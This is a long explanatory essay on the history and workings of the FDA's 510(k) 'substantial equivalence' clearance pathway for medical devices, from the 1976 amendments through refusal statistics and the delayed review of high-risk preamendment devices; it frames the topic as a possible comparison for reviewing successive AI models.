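# The 510(k) pathway for medical devices: why a limited premarket check lasted, and what it suggests for reviewing successive AI models

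## US medical device regulation before and after 1976

Most medical devices that need government review reach the US market through the 510(k) pathway. A manufacturer notifies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it plans to sell a new device and claims that the device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one already lawfully on sale, called the predicate. If the FDA accepts the claim, it clears the new device. Clearance is legally distinct from approval, a fuller review in which the manufacturer must show that the device itself is safe and effective. The pathway is named after section 510(k) of the federal food and drug statute, a provision that Congress added with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. The pathway has outlasted repeated calls for reform, and it offers a comparison for artificial intelligence, where developers already judge new models partly against earlier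 ones.

### Policing devices through the courts

The first federal food and drug law, passed in 1906, didn't cover devices. Congress added them in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which gave the FDA much the same powers over devices as over drugs, except that only new drugs had to go through the agency before sale. According to the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Medical Device Amendments of 1975* (1975), a report on an early version of the device bill, lawmakers in 1938 had in mind surgical instruments, trusses, orthopedic shoes and many quack devices. An expert could usually tell whether such devices worked, so lawmakers were mainly concerned that labels be truthful.

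The FDA could therefore act only after a device was on the market, and only if it was "adulterated" (unsterile, for example) or "misbranded" (improperly labeled). It then had to ask a court for a seizure or an injunction, or recommend prosecution. In *The Medical Device Amendments of 1976*, the lawyer Gordon Needleman (1976) called this way of policing devices expensive and time-consuming, and two cases support his view. The Relaxicisor, a slimming aid that sent electric shocks through the muscles, took five years of litigation and about half a million dollars to remove from the market. The FDA first seized the Diapulse, a heat-generating machine, in December 1965 but did not get an injunction until 1972.

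President Kennedy sent Congress a drug bill and a device bill together, according to Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's chief counsel from 1971 to 1975, who spoke at a workshop recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010). In 1962, after the disaster of thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, Congress passed the drug bill, which made manufacturers prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It promised to take up devices the following year but did not pass a medical device bill until 1976.

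Meanwhile, the courts expanded the FDA's reach. A federal appeals court held in 1968 that a nylon suture was a drug, and in 1969 the Supreme Court held the same for a laboratory disc used to test antibiotics, which never touches a patient. The FDA then classified soft contact lenses, pregnancy kits and some intrauterine devices (IUDs) as drugs. Hutt thought that either the FDA would keep classifying devices as drugs whenever it thought necessary, or Congress would have to write a device law. This gave manufacturers their own reason to want a statute, since without one the FDA could require their products to go through the full drug-approval process.

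### The Cooper report, the pacemakers and the Dalkon Shield

President Nixon asked for a study in 1969, and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), the FDA's parent department, gave the job to Theodore Cooper, director of the National Heart and Lung Institute. His group reported in 1970. Cooper (1975) later told a House subcommittee that the group had searched the scientific literature for accounts of harm associated with devices and found 10,000 injuries, 731 of them fatal. In the Senate committee's breakdown, heart valves accounted for 512 of the deaths and pacemakers for 89. IUDs accounted for 8,000 injuries and 10 deaths.

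These figures were used to argue for legislation, but they are rough. They depend on what doctors chose to publish, and without a count of devices in use they give no rate of harm. Cooper himself said that accurate statistics did not exist. An FDA search of death certificates covering only ten states over ten years found 858 deaths directly related to devices, so the literature search probably missed many cases. Even after the law passed, the GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the FDA had no comprehensive system for collecting and analyzing data on device problems.

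Cooper's group recommended sorting devices into three categories: those needing only general controls, those needing standards, and those needing review before sale. It also asked for manufacturer registration, good manufacturing practice rules and better records. It did not say what to do about products already on the market. The FDA began work on the plan without waiting for Congress. It asked manufacturers what they sold, received reports of some 8,000 devices from about 1,000 firms, and set up expert panels to classify them. Hutt admitted that the agency had no clear legal authority for these steps and said it took them partly to get the attention of the House.

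Pacemakers were one of two kinds of device that did more than the statistics to advance the bill. Cooper told the subcommittee that recalls since 1972 had involved about 23,000 pacemakers, and that companies had found defects and started recalls without telling the FDA. James O'Reilly (2019), in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?*, describes a more local trigger. In 1973 some pacemaker leads sold by General Electric failed in Florida patients, with deadly results, and the company was alleged to have known of the risk without properly warning of it. Paul Rogers, a Florida congressman whose district had many retired voters, took up the matter in the House health subcommittee.

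About two million American women used the Dalkon Shield, an IUD, before its dangers became widely known. Suzanne Junod, the FDA's historian, writes in the Food and Drug Law Journal (2017) that its users had an estimated five times the risk of pelvic infection of other IUD users. More than 200,000 women eventually sought compensation, and the costs bankrupted the manufacturer. The case also showed how arbitrary the line between drugs and devices had become, because the FDA regulated IUDs that contained copper or progesterone as drugs, while the biologically inert Dalkon Shield came under the weaker device rules. An Army doctor told senators that he could bend a paperclip into an IUD and start inserting it without informing either the women or the FDA. At a Senate hearing in January 1975, every witness, including the FDA commissioner, supported a pending bill and said it would have prevented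 many of the deaths and much of the illness. Congress passed a different version of the bill a year later.

### What the industry wanted

O'Reilly was the junior member of the industry's negotiating team in 1975 and 1976, when he worked for Procter & Gamble, which sold hospital drapes and patient-care kits. He wrote more than four decades later, as a professor at the University of Cincinnati's College of Medicine, and is open about having represented the industry. The industry saw drug approval in the early 1970s as slow, expensive and secretive. Several large device makers had drug subsidiaries and knew the process well, and they saw the new law as a chance to keep it from being applied to their devices. The team spent most of its effort on the wording for high-risk devices, aiming to keep premarket approval from copying the drug process.

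In 1972 Hutt's office devised a shortcut for nonprescription drugs. Expert panels wrote one standard for each class of use, such as preventing tooth decay, that listed the permitted active ingredients and limited the claims manufacturers could make. The industry team expected device regulation to work the same way. Panels would classify each type of device, the FDA would write standards for the middle group, and manufacturers of novel products would petition for a suitable class.

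The administration held a similar view. The White House's *Medical Device Amendments of 1976* (1976), the file that aides prepared for President Gerald Ford before he signed the law, includes a letter in which HEW endorses the principle that "the least regulation consistent with public health protection is the best". The president's budget office noted that HEW, the industry and Congress all strongly supported the bill and called this unanimity unusual. But while Congress was still considering the bill, the consumer group Public Citizen asked whether it would reduce injuries and deaths or simply strengthen the largest companies. O'Reilly gives that suspicion some support. He says the industry team drafted its preferred wording for premarket approval in a way that favored experienced and well-funded applicants.

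### What Congress created in 1976

President Ford signed the Medical Device Amendments on 28 May 1976. They sort device types into three classes according to the controls needed to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness.

- **Class I** covers devices for which general controls are enough. These include registration, record-keeping and good manufacturing practice. A device also belongs here if too little information exists to judge the controls, so long as it is not for supporting life or preventing serious impairment of health and presents no potential unreasonable risk.
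- **Class II** covers devices for which general controls are not enough, but for which enough information exists to write a performance standard that would supply the assurance.
- **Class III** covers devices for which neither general controls nor a standard can supply the assurance, because the information is lacking, and which support or sustain life, matter substantially in preventing impairment of health, or present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. These need premarket approval (PMA).

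Testimony to the Senate health committee gives present-day examples of each class: tongue depressors and crutches in Class I, angioplasty catheters in Class II, and pacemakers and heart valves in Class III.

A device type's class reflects how much control it needs, but a new device's route to market also depended heavily on the date the law was enacted, 28 May 1976. Devices of a type already on sale before then, called preamendment devices, could stay on sale. Panels assigned each type to a class, but the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) stresses that neither the panels nor the FDA assessed whether individual devices were safe or effective. Manufacturers of preamendment Class III devices would have to apply for approval only after the FDA issued a regulation calling for applications, and the FDA was late in issuing those regulations.

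The manufacturer of a new device had to notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling it. If the device was substantially equivalent to one sold before the 1976 amendments, it entered the market on the same terms and in the same class. A device with no equivalent went automatically into Class III, whatever its risk, and its manufacturer had to obtain approval or persuade the FDA to move it to a lower class. According to O'Reilly, under the original law the manufacturer could start selling the device if the FDA had not acted within the 90 days.

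The three classes therefore made little difference to a new device that resembled an old one until the FDA wrote standards for Class II and called for approval applications in Class III. Before then, the Institute of Medicine points out, devices in all three classes faced the same test for entry, which was likeness to something sold before 1976. A company needed very little proof that a device was "old". O'Reilly still has a paperweight that reproduces a shipping receipt from May 1976, when Procter & Gamble sent a few cases of its hospital products from Memphis to a warehouse 38 minutes away in Mississippi. Crossing the state line put the products in interstate commerce before the deadline, which was lawful and spared them review.

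### A temporary bridge

O'Reilly says that the negotiators meant equivalence as a temporary route to market for new products, until the FDA had classified devices and written the standards. Regulation would then rely mainly on classification. But the funding did not arrive, and comparison with a predicate became the main benchmark.

O'Reilly's account calls for some caution because he represented an interested party and is looking back on a law that he thinks went wrong. Some of his details need checking against other records. He gives 751 deaths for the Cooper study, where Cooper and the Senate committee both gave 731, and he does not remember why the negotiators chose the words "substantial equivalence". He also says that the industry preferred comparison to any screening for safety and effectiveness, so the arrangement suited his side however long it lasted.

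Junod, in the Food and Drug Law Journal, also describes the 510(k) provision as a temporary arrangement that became permanent. Hutt, who negotiated for the government, told the Institute of Medicine that section 510(k) began as a reporting duty, so that the FDA would know what was on the market and could set priorities. He said the drafters expected the agency to revise its idea of substantial equivalence over time. The bill gave the panels one year from the first funding to recommend a class for every type of device sold before the amendments, but the FDA did not finish classification until 1988.

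The budget papers also support O'Reilly on funding. HEW estimated that the device program would need to grow from 281 positions and $8.2 million in 1976 to 1,428 positions and $50.1 million in 1979. The budget office had not reviewed those estimates when Ford signed the bill, and HEW had earlier told Congress that it would not seek extra funds for 1977.

The drafters set no deadline in the law for reviewing old high-risk devices. O'Reilly counts this as one of their failures, but Hutt regarded open-ended timing as sensible because Congress had tried fixed deadlines before. The food additive law of 1958 gave manufacturers three years to get approval for products already on sale, and Congress had to extend the time twice. So the drafters do seem to have intended to move on from comparing new devices with old ones, but this depended on an agency with the staff and the will to do it.

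### How devices reach the market

The Institute of Medicine reported in 2011 that about one-third of devices entered the market through a 510(k) notification, while about 67% were exempt from any review before sale. Another 1% came through premarket approval and 1% by other means, such as a special exemption for humanitarian devices. These shares come from a GAO count of 50,189 devices that manufacturers listed with the FDA between October 2002 and September 2007. Among devices that needed review, more than nine in ten went through the 510(k) pathway. The exempt group is large because in 1997 Congress dropped the notification requirement for most Class I devices and some Class II devices.

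That count is almost two decades old, and no comparable count of all listed devices seems to have replaced it. Later official figures tend to track the outcomes of applications. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (2016) reports that in 2015 the FDA approved 98% of the premarket approval applications it accepted for review and found 85% of accepted 510(k) devices substantially equivalent. Those percentages don't show how many devices take each route.

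### A weak equilibrium

The 510(k) pathway can be described as a weak equilibrium, meaning that it gives less protection than its critics wanted, but nobody able to change it has had enough reason to do so. The phrase does not have its game-theory meaning here. In 1973 Sidney Wolfe of the Health Research Group told senators that review before sale was the key to protecting the public, and he questioned whether standards alone would guarantee safety. Checking whether a new device is similar enough to one already on the market falls well short of what he wanted, whatever the injury record turns out to be.

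The rule persists as long as most reviewed devices reach the market through a legal test that compares them with a predicate. Congress or the FDA can change the fees, paperwork, evidence or choice of predicates without ending it. The rule would have ended if Congress had replaced the test, or if the FDA had required most of these devices to be shown safe and effective individually, without reference to a predicate. It could also end without a change in the statute if reviewers demanded so much direct evidence that the comparison became a formality. The evidence the FDA asks for therefore matters as much as the wording of the law. Exempting more device types from review also shrinks the pathway, but it loosens oversight, whereas the pathway's critics wanted stricter review.

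## How the FDA judges substantial equivalence

Congress did not define "substantially equivalent" in the 1976 law. The only explanation was a paragraph in a House committee report, which Shapiro (2014) reproduces in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*. The committee did not want to limit the term to identical devices or stretch it to every device with the same purpose. It thought new devices that differed from older ones in materials, design or energy source should go into Class III, because such differences affect how much anyone knows about a device's safety.

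The FDA interpreted "substantial equivalence" generously. Every refusal created work, since the agency then had to review an application for approval or move the device to a lower class. The Institute of Medicine attributes the high rate of favorable findings partly to a shortage of staff. The agency published its own definition in the 1986 memorandum *Premarket Notification Review Program*, after several years of discussion that began with its Premarket Notification Criticism Task Force. Congress wrote that definition into the statute with the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, which ended the fear that a court might find the FDA's practice unlawful.

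Under the 1990 definition, a new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. If its technology is also the same, it qualifies as substantially equivalent. If its technology is different, the manufacturer's information must show that the device is as safe and effective as a lawfully marketed device, and the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Technology counts as different only if there is a significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features. The changes that the House committee wanted to send to Class III can therefore pass if the evidence supports them.

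### Five questions in order

The FDA's guidance *The 510(k) Program* (2014) turns the definition into five questions that reviewers answer in order. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it describes how the agency reviews filings. In an invented example, a company wants to sell a urinary catheter with a new polymer coating that makes the tube slippery and easier to insert. It names as its predicate a catheter already on sale with an older slippery coating.

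Reviewers first check that the predicate is lawfully marketed. It can be a preamendment device that does not need premarket approval, a device that the FDA has moved down from Class III, or a device that the FDA has already cleared. Since 1990, companies have not had to trace a cleared predicate back to 1976. A device that the FDA has taken off the market, or that a court has found adulterated or misbranded, cannot be a predicate. The company chooses the predicate and needs only one, but it may cite several if they share the same intended use, as when a new dialysis catheter combines the outer part of one model with the tip of another. It may not cite one device for its intended use and another, with a different use, for its technology, which the FDA calls a "split predicate". The older catheter in the example is still lawfully on sale, so the review continues.

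The second question is whether the two devices have the same intended use, meaning the same general purpose. Manufacturers state narrower "indications for use", which name the condition and patients the device is for. Two devices can have different indications but the same intended use. A plate for fractures in the middle of a long bone and a plate for fractures at its ends have different indications, but both hold broken long bones in place.

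The FDA treats a new indication as a new intended use when it raises safety or effectiveness questions that a comparison with the predicate cannot settle. In one FDA example, a manufacturer wants to sell a surgical device cleared for destroying heart tissue as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The technology is similar, but the treatment requires a complex pattern of scars across the heart and carries a greater risk of damage, and only a study of patients' outcomes can show whether it works. Reviewers look closely at changes of this kind, and at moves from adults to children or from hospital to home, but only about one refusal in ten rests on a new intended use.

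Reviewers judge intended use from the manufacturer's proposed labeling. Since 1997 they have generally been unable to refuse a device because doctors might use it for something else, though the FDA can require a warning on the label. Both catheters in the example drain the bladder in the same kinds of patient, so they have the same intended use.

Third, reviewers ask whether the technology is the same, comparing materials, design, energy source and other features such as software. If these match, the FDA can find the device equivalent here. Identical devices are rare, however, and the new catheter's coating has a different chemical composition. When the technology differs, the review continues and the company must satisfy two further questions.

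The fourth question is whether the difference raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA defines a different question as one that did not apply to the predicate and that poses a significant concern for the new device. Reviewers would want to know whether the new polymer irritates tissue, stays on the tube and reduces friction. Those questions also applied to the older coating, so the catheter passes this step even if the answers differ.

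If the company had instead chosen a coating that becomes slippery only when a small electric current warms it, the predicate would still be lawful, the intended use the same and the technology different. But reviewers would have to ask whether the heat could burn the patient, which they never had to ask about an unheated catheter. The FDA would refuse this version without judging how well it performed. The agency gives a similar example, in which a manufacturer compares a laser tool for dissecting embryos with a mechanical one. The laser's heat raises a safety concern that the mechanical tool did not.

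The result depends a good deal on how broadly reviewers phrase the question. "Does the catheter injure tissue?" applies to both versions, while "Does the heat injure tissue?" applies to only one. According to the Institute of Medicine, the FDA has interpreted the rule as excluding only devices that raise new types of question, which favors the broader phrasing. The FDA says it rarely refuses a device at this step, although devices commonly differ in technology from their predicates.

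The fifth question is whether the company's test methods are acceptable and whether the data show equivalence. The company with the unheated catheter might propose tests of friction, wear and tissue reaction. If a catheter for blood vessels already carries the same polymer, the company can cite it as a "reference device" to support its methods. A reference device is not a predicate, and it is less useful if doctors use it in a very different part of the body. If the results show that the new coating lasts as long as the old one and doesn't irritate tissue more, the FDA issues an order finding the catheter equivalent, and the company can sell it.

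### What evidence the FDA asks for

The FDA asks for more evidence when the two devices differ more. It says it starts with the least demanding kind and moves to more demanding kinds only when that is not enough. It begins with a description of the materials, design and specifications, but very few filings rely on description alone. Bench tests come next and can cover strength, fatigue, sterility, shelf life, electrical interference and software. The FDA typically asks for animal studies or tests of tissue reaction only when other laboratory tests are insufficient. Clinical data come last, and in 2014 the FDA's main device review office asked for them in fewer than 10% of 510(k) filings.

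When the FDA requests clinical data, it is usually because a laboratory cannot reproduce how people will use the device. New software that changes how a glucose meter or a blood pressure cuff interprets readings may need testing on patients. A flexible version of a device whose predicate is rigid may also need it if the two perform very differently in laboratory tests. A separate FDA center reviews products that protect the blood supply, and filings for those typically include clinical data. The new catheter would probably need only laboratory and tissue tests, since these can measure wear, friction and irritation fairly directly.

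The agency may also ask for more evidence across a whole technology than it did for earlier devices of the same type if there is a pattern of injuries or published reports of poor results. It may ask for less if the technology has a long record of safe use.

Since 1997, when a device differs in technology from its predicate, the statute has allowed the FDA to request only the information necessary to decide whether the two are equivalent. The FDA must also consider the "least burdensome" way for the manufacturer to show equivalence. As amended in 2012, the provision defines "necessary" as the minimum information that would support a finding of equivalence, and it states that these limits do not change the standard for equivalence.

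The FDA treats the principle as good practice for the whole review, so it moves up from descriptions to clinical data one step at a time. The agency points out that a clinical study is sometimes the least burdensome way to answer a question, and it can still refuse a device when the evidence falls short. But reviewers can request only information that bears on the comparison with the older device. For example, a company that makes a coated catheter may have to show that it irritates tissue no more than the older one, but not that patients are better off with a coated catheter than an uncoated one, unless the company claims so.

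The 1997 law also narrowed reviews. The FDA can no longer refuse a filing because the manufacturer has broken the rules on good manufacturing practice, unless it finds a substantial likelihood that the violation could seriously endanger health.

### From 90 days' notice to an FDA order

The 1990 Act ended the default that O'Reilly described, which let a company start selling if 90 days passed without an FDA decision. Under the Act, a device is substantially equivalent only if the FDA "by order has found" that it meets the test, so the manufacturer must wait for that order, commonly called "510(k) clearance", before selling.

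The statute still requires manufacturers to notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling a device. The agency has also agreed to decide 95% of filings within 90 days, as one of its commitments in return for the user fees that device makers pay to help fund its reviews. Those 90 days include only the time a filing is with the agency. Filings received in fiscal year 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023) spent an average of 75 days with the agency and 66 with the manufacturer, for a total of 141, according to FDA figures.

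### What happens after a refusal

The FDA distinguishes two kinds of refusal. One is for evidence too weak to show equivalence. For example, if the company's wear tests were too short to show that the unheated coating stays on, reviewers would first ask for more data. If the response was still inadequate, they would refuse, but the company could run longer tests and file again.

In the other kind, the FDA decides that the device does not belong in the 510(k) pathway because it has no valid predicate, has a new intended use or raises different questions of safety. The heated catheter is an example. More data would not help, because the device automatically falls into Class III. Its manufacturer must apply for premarket approval or, if the risk is low or moderate, ask for De Novo classification.

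Premarket approval typically involves a clinical trial, an advisory panel review and a factory inspection. Few companies take this route. The FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2025) records 89 applications in fiscal 2025, including major supplements to earlier approvals, while the agency received 3,966 filings under 510(k) that year. For most of the fiscal 2023 applications, FDA review time averaged 168 days, more than twice the average for a 510(k) filing.

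De Novo classification is for devices that are new but not especially dangerous. The manufacturer asks the FDA to create a new device type in Class I or Class II. The FDA must find that the controls for that class provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and it weighs the probable benefits against the probable risks. For the heated catheter, it might set requirements called special controls, such as a maximum surface temperature and a test for it that every later manufacturer must perform. Until 2012 a company had to receive a refusal before it could make a De Novo request, but now it can apply directly. The FDA can decline the request, for instance if it finds a suitable predicate.

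Once the FDA grants the request, the heated catheter becomes a predicate, and the next company with a heated catheter can compare its product with the first one in a 510(k) notification. The first company has to show that the benefits justify the risks, while later companies only have to match its device and meet the special controls. For many years companies seldom made such requests. Shapiro counted only 47 new device types that the FDA had created in this way by May 2014.

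### How often the FDA refuses

From 1976 to 2009, the FDA found only 1% to 4% of notifications each year not substantially equivalent, according to the Institute of Medicine. The rate was even lower for devices with new technology, which made up about 15% of the Class II and Class III filings that the FDA decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007. It found 99.5% of them equivalent. This figure is more striking because a change in technology allows reviewers to consider evidence of safety and effectiveness.

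Recent refusal rates are slightly higher. Among devices that were filed in fiscal 2023 and have received a decision, the FDA refused 4.6%. The rate was 4.7% for fiscal 2024 and 4.2% for fiscal 2025. The table shows the status of filings from these years as of 30 June 2026. It omits filings that accredited outside reviewers handled and a few that ended in other ways.

| Fiscal year of filing | Accepted for review | Found equivalent | Refused | Withdrawn or deleted | Still pending |
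|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,684 | 3,108 | 148 | 419 | 0 |
| 2024 | 3,462 | 2,886 | 141 | 425 | 3 |
| 2025 | 3,867 | 3,234 | 143 | 386 | 98 |

The figures for fiscal 2026 are too incomplete to compare. The refusal rate was 1.4%, but 1,450 filings were still waiting for a decision, and easy cases tend to finish first.

The refusal rate leaves out filings that ended without a decision, which are almost three times as common as refusals. A manufacturer may withdraw a filing because it expects a refusal or because its plans for the product have changed. The FDA deletes a filing when the manufacturer does not answer its questions in time. If every withdrawn or deleted filing from fiscal 2023 counted as a failure, the failure rate would rise from 4.6% of decisions to about 15% of accepted filings. The Congressional Research Service's 85% figure for 2015 seems to reflect this wider count.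 But 15% would overstate the share of devices that the FDA kept off the market, since some companies file again with better data and succeed.

The FDA turned back 781 filings from fiscal 2023 at an initial check before full review, about a fifth of the total, and later accepted 659 of them. In fiscal 2025 it turned back about 7%. Accepted filings from fiscal 2023 went through an average of 1.67 rounds of review before a decision, so reviewers often asked for more information when they might have refused.

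Advice before filing makes the rate even harder to interpret. Companies can ask FDA staff in advance whether a predicate is suitable and which tests they should run. Some then improve their filing, choose another route or drop the product, and none of these outcomes is recorded as a refusal. The practice seems to be growing. McCarty (2025) reported in *FDA's MDUFA report suggests pre-sub interactions increasing* that device makers were increasingly keen to consult reviewers. According to MedTech Dive, the draft user-fee agreement for 2028 to 2032 includes a faster process for such advice.

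A low refusal rate could therefore mean that the test is easy, or that it is demanding but companies know how to prepare for it. The 99.5% figure does not show which is true, because it too counts only filings that reached a decision. A better measure would follow a group of proposed devices from the first request for advice and record which ones were changed or dropped, but the FDA's published totals do not include this.

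### What clearance certifies

When the FDA clears the unheated catheter, it certifies that the catheter is as safe and effective as its predicate and has the same intended use. It also places the new catheter in the same class, under the same controls. It does not certify that either catheter is safe in its own right. The Institute of Medicine found that, with limited exceptions, a finding of equivalence does not reflect an FDA evaluation of either device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA took this position from the start, and the Supreme Court accepted it in 1996.

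This matters most when nobody has assessed the predicate. Suppose the older coating sheds particles that injure one patient in a hundred, and nobody has studied the problem. A new coating that sheds the same amount could pass all five questions. The FDA would be right to conclude that the new catheter is as safe as the old one, but no one would know how safe either one is. Better test data on the new catheter would not solve this, because reviewers would still compare it with the old one.

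For this reason the Institute of Medicine concluded that the FDA could not turn the 510(k) process into an evaluation of safety and effectiveness as long as any previously cleared device could be the standard. It did not conclude that cleared devices are generally dangerous or see a public health crisis, and it accepted that long use in medical practice gives some confidence in the older devices. But that confidence depends on doctors noticing and reporting harm, and the Institute found the available information on devices after sale too poor to be a useful guide to their safety.

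Shapiro, a lawyer at a Washington firm who defends the pathway, argues that clearance is stronger evidence of safety than this account allows. The FDA puts a device type into Class I or Class II only if the controls for that class provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The comparison then shows that the new device belongs to the type and that its features introduce no hazards the FDA hasn't considered. In his view, the classification and the comparison together provide the assurance. The FDA partly supports this view in its 2014 guidance, where it says it relies in part on its earlier determination that there is reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for the predicate.

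Shapiro's argument depends on how sound the original classification and its controls were. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine reported that the FDA had not issued performance standards or special controls for the vast majority of Class II device types. Shapiro replies that the agency mainly uses guidance documents on the content of filings as special controls, and his search of its database in June 2014 returned 481 results. That count is rough and includes drafts. By then the FDA had issued more than 1,800 regulations classifying device types, though not all were in Class II.

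Shapiro's case is strongest for device types that came through De Novo classification, because the FDA examined a particular device and decided what controls it needed. It is weaker for types that were on sale in 1976, because the panels that classified them did not assess individual devices, as he largely concedes.

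## Grandfathered devices and the delayed call for approval applications

Congress meant the devices on sale in 1976 to face scrutiny eventually. Once panels had classified a type of device, the FDA was to write a performance standard for it if it was in Class II, covering matters such as construction, testing and labeling, or call for approval applications if it was in Class III. Until then, new devices of that type could be cleared by comparison with those already on sale.

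The FDA finished the Class III part in December 2019, more than 43 years after the law passed. It never carried out the Class II part as Congress designed it.

### Classifying a type

A device type is a generic category with a particular intended use, according to GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009), a report on high-risk device types that had not yet gone through full approval. All scalpels form one type because they are all meant to cut tissue, whoever makes them. The panels looked at the risks of each type, including the risk that the devices would not work, and recommended a class.

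Suppose ten companies sold the same type of artificial hip in 1976, and one company's model worked loose within two years. The panel had to decide what controls that type of hip needed, but it did not have to find out which model was failing. All ten models would end up in the same class.

Devices of a Class III type therefore needed individual review but had not necessarily received it. The Institute of Medicine points out that Congress planned no such review at any stage for Class I and Class II devices. Congress expected the FDA to deal with unsafe or ineffective devices case by case after sale, and it relied on the performance standard to protect patients who used a Class II device.

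### What the cut-off date rewarded

A cut-off date can reward a company for shipping quickly. In May 1976 Procter & Gamble hurried out a shipment from Memphis of gowns, drapes and kits, such as tubes for feeding patients, and it did not have to show that hospitals had used any of them for any length of time. O'Reilly says some manufacturers learned only after 28 May that a shipment could make a product "old", and then had to file with the FDA. Two companies with the same product could therefore be treated differently because of the legal advice they had received.

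Drapes and feeding tubes carry modest risks, so this shipment probably mattered little to patients. But the same date applied to heart pumps and artificial hips, for which being "old" mattered much more because it put off the need for approval until the FDA called for it. The Institute of Medicine took some comfort from old devices' long use in medical practice, but a product could qualify as old with very little use before that date.

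Grandfathering gave existing sellers an advantage over later competitors. Shapiro, in a 2013 article on how the 1976 law went wrong, says that Congress wrote the equivalence provision because it was concerned about this advantage. Letting newcomers in on the same terms was fair to companies, but it increased the number that gained from delay. Once the FDA called for approval applications for a type of device, every device of that type needed approval to stay on the market, including the equivalents the agency had cleared since 1976. A call could therefore disrupt more products the longer the FDA waited.

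### The first fourteen years

The FDA fell behind on every step. Classification alone took until 1988, although Shapiro counts 14 years, which would put the end at 1990.

Congress considered performance standards so central to Class II that it made them the class's heading in the Act, *Public Law 94-295* (1976). According to Shapiro, the FDA issued none before 1990. About twenty years after the Act, *FDA Regulatory Programs*, an article in the trade magazine MD+DI, reported a single standard for roughly 1,100 Class II devices. It covered monitors that sound an alarm when an infant stops breathing. The two accounts are consistent if the FDA issued that standard after 1990.

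By 1988, the FDA had called for approval applications for only 9 of about 150 preamendment Class III device types, according to GAO. The FDA's *515 Program Initiative*, a web page on the backlog, puts the starting number of types at more than 170. O'Reilly's figure of ten out of 1,200 Class III devices by 1990 seems to count something other than types, but it also suggests slow progress. The procedure was long because, for each type, the FDA had to publish a proposed regulation, take comments, let manufacturers argue for a lower class based on new information, and then publish a final regulation.

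### A schedule without an end date

In the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, Congress made performance standards optional and let the FDA use other special controls instead, such as patient registries, postmarket studies or guidelines. The agency no longer had to write the standards, which it had not been doing. Many device types were in Class III partly because nobody knew enough to write a standard for them. Under the new definition, a type could move to Class II if other controls would provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

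Congress also required the FDA, before 1 December 1995, to order manufacturers to send in what they knew about the safety and effectiveness of each remaining type, and then to decide whether the type belonged in Class III. If the FDA kept a type there, it had 12 months to set a schedule for requiring applications. Congress set no deadline for finishing the work, and the House committee told the agency to take account of its "priorities and limited resources".

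The plan the FDA announced in May 1994 covered 117 types on which the agency had not yet begun to act. Its schedule already ran past the Act's deadlines. For 58 types, the FDA planned to collect information until 1998, about three years after its final decisions were due. The FDA gave priority to 15 types that it judged an unreasonably high risk to public health, because serious questions about their safety or effectiveness were unresolved and seemed likely to remain so. The table shows what had happened to each group by October 2008, according to GAO.

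| FDA's grouping in 1994 | Types | Moved to a lower class | Approval now required | Still eligible for 510(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 15 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| On sale, not then candidates for a lower class | 27 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Likely to move to a lower class | 31 | 23 | 1 | 7 |
| Little used or abandoned | 44 | 4 | 39 | 1 |
| Total | 117 | 45 | 53 | 19 |

The FDA had settled 98 of the 117 types, but that total overstates its progress. Of the 53 types for which it now required approval, 39 belonged to a group of devices that had fallen into little or no use. The agency had planned to deal with that group in one proposed regulation and expected few viable applications. Of the 73 types outside that group, 41 moved to a lower class, 14 needed approval and 18 were still undecided.

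Moving a device type to a lower class also took preparation. *Reclassification of preamendments devices*, a report in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet, describes a 2000 rule that moved 28 device types from Class III to Class II. The FDA had proposed moving 38 but held back ten, six of them because no guidance existed that could serve as special controls.

### High-risk devices still cleared in the 2000s

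In 2007 Congress told GAO to study the 510(k) pathway. GAO found that in fiscal years 2003 to 2007 the FDA had cleared 228 filings for 24 types of Class III device. The FDA's databases listed 66% of these filings as implantable, life-sustaining or a significant risk to patients, compared with 25% of cleared Class II filings. The Class III filings included 34 for screw systems used in spinal surgery, 30 for automated external defibrillators and 20 for metal-on-metal hip joints.

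The metal hips were among the 15 device types that the FDA had given priority in 1994. In 2002 it rejected a petition to loosen the rules for the hips by moving them to a lower class, and in 2005 it received another. It was still reviewing the second petition in October 2008. The review delayed the decision to tighten the rules, and manufacturers could meanwhile keep getting new metal hips cleared.

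Reviewers refused 29% of Class III filings in those five years, against 3% of Class II filings. GAO reviewed the files for fiscal years 2005 to 2007 and found that 44 of the 65 Class III refusals involved a new intended use or new types of safety or effectiveness question, while only 8 were due to insufficient performance data. Reviewers were mostly refusing devices that differed too much from their predicates.

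GAO recommended that the FDA quickly either move each remaining device type to a lower class or require approval applications for it. The FDA's parent department agreed but gave no date, and officials said they would act as resources and priorities allowed. Public Citizen saw the lack of a time frame as a strong sign that the matter was on the FDA's "back burner".

### The last 26 types

In 2009 the FDA counted 26 device types that still needed a decision and asked manufacturers for information on all of them. Late that year it began a program named after section 515, the part of the statute on premarket approval. For each type, staff would weigh the existing evidence, consult a panel, publish a proposal, consider comments and issue a final decision.

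In July 2012 Congress changed the legal form of that decision from a regulation to an administrative order. Regulations were slow partly because the FDA had to send major proposals to its parent department and the White House budget office before publishing them, as the Institute of Medicine noted. Under the new process, the FDA still had to publish a proposed order and consider public comments, and the 2012 law also required a panel meeting on each device type. The old arrangement continued until the FDA made a decision final.

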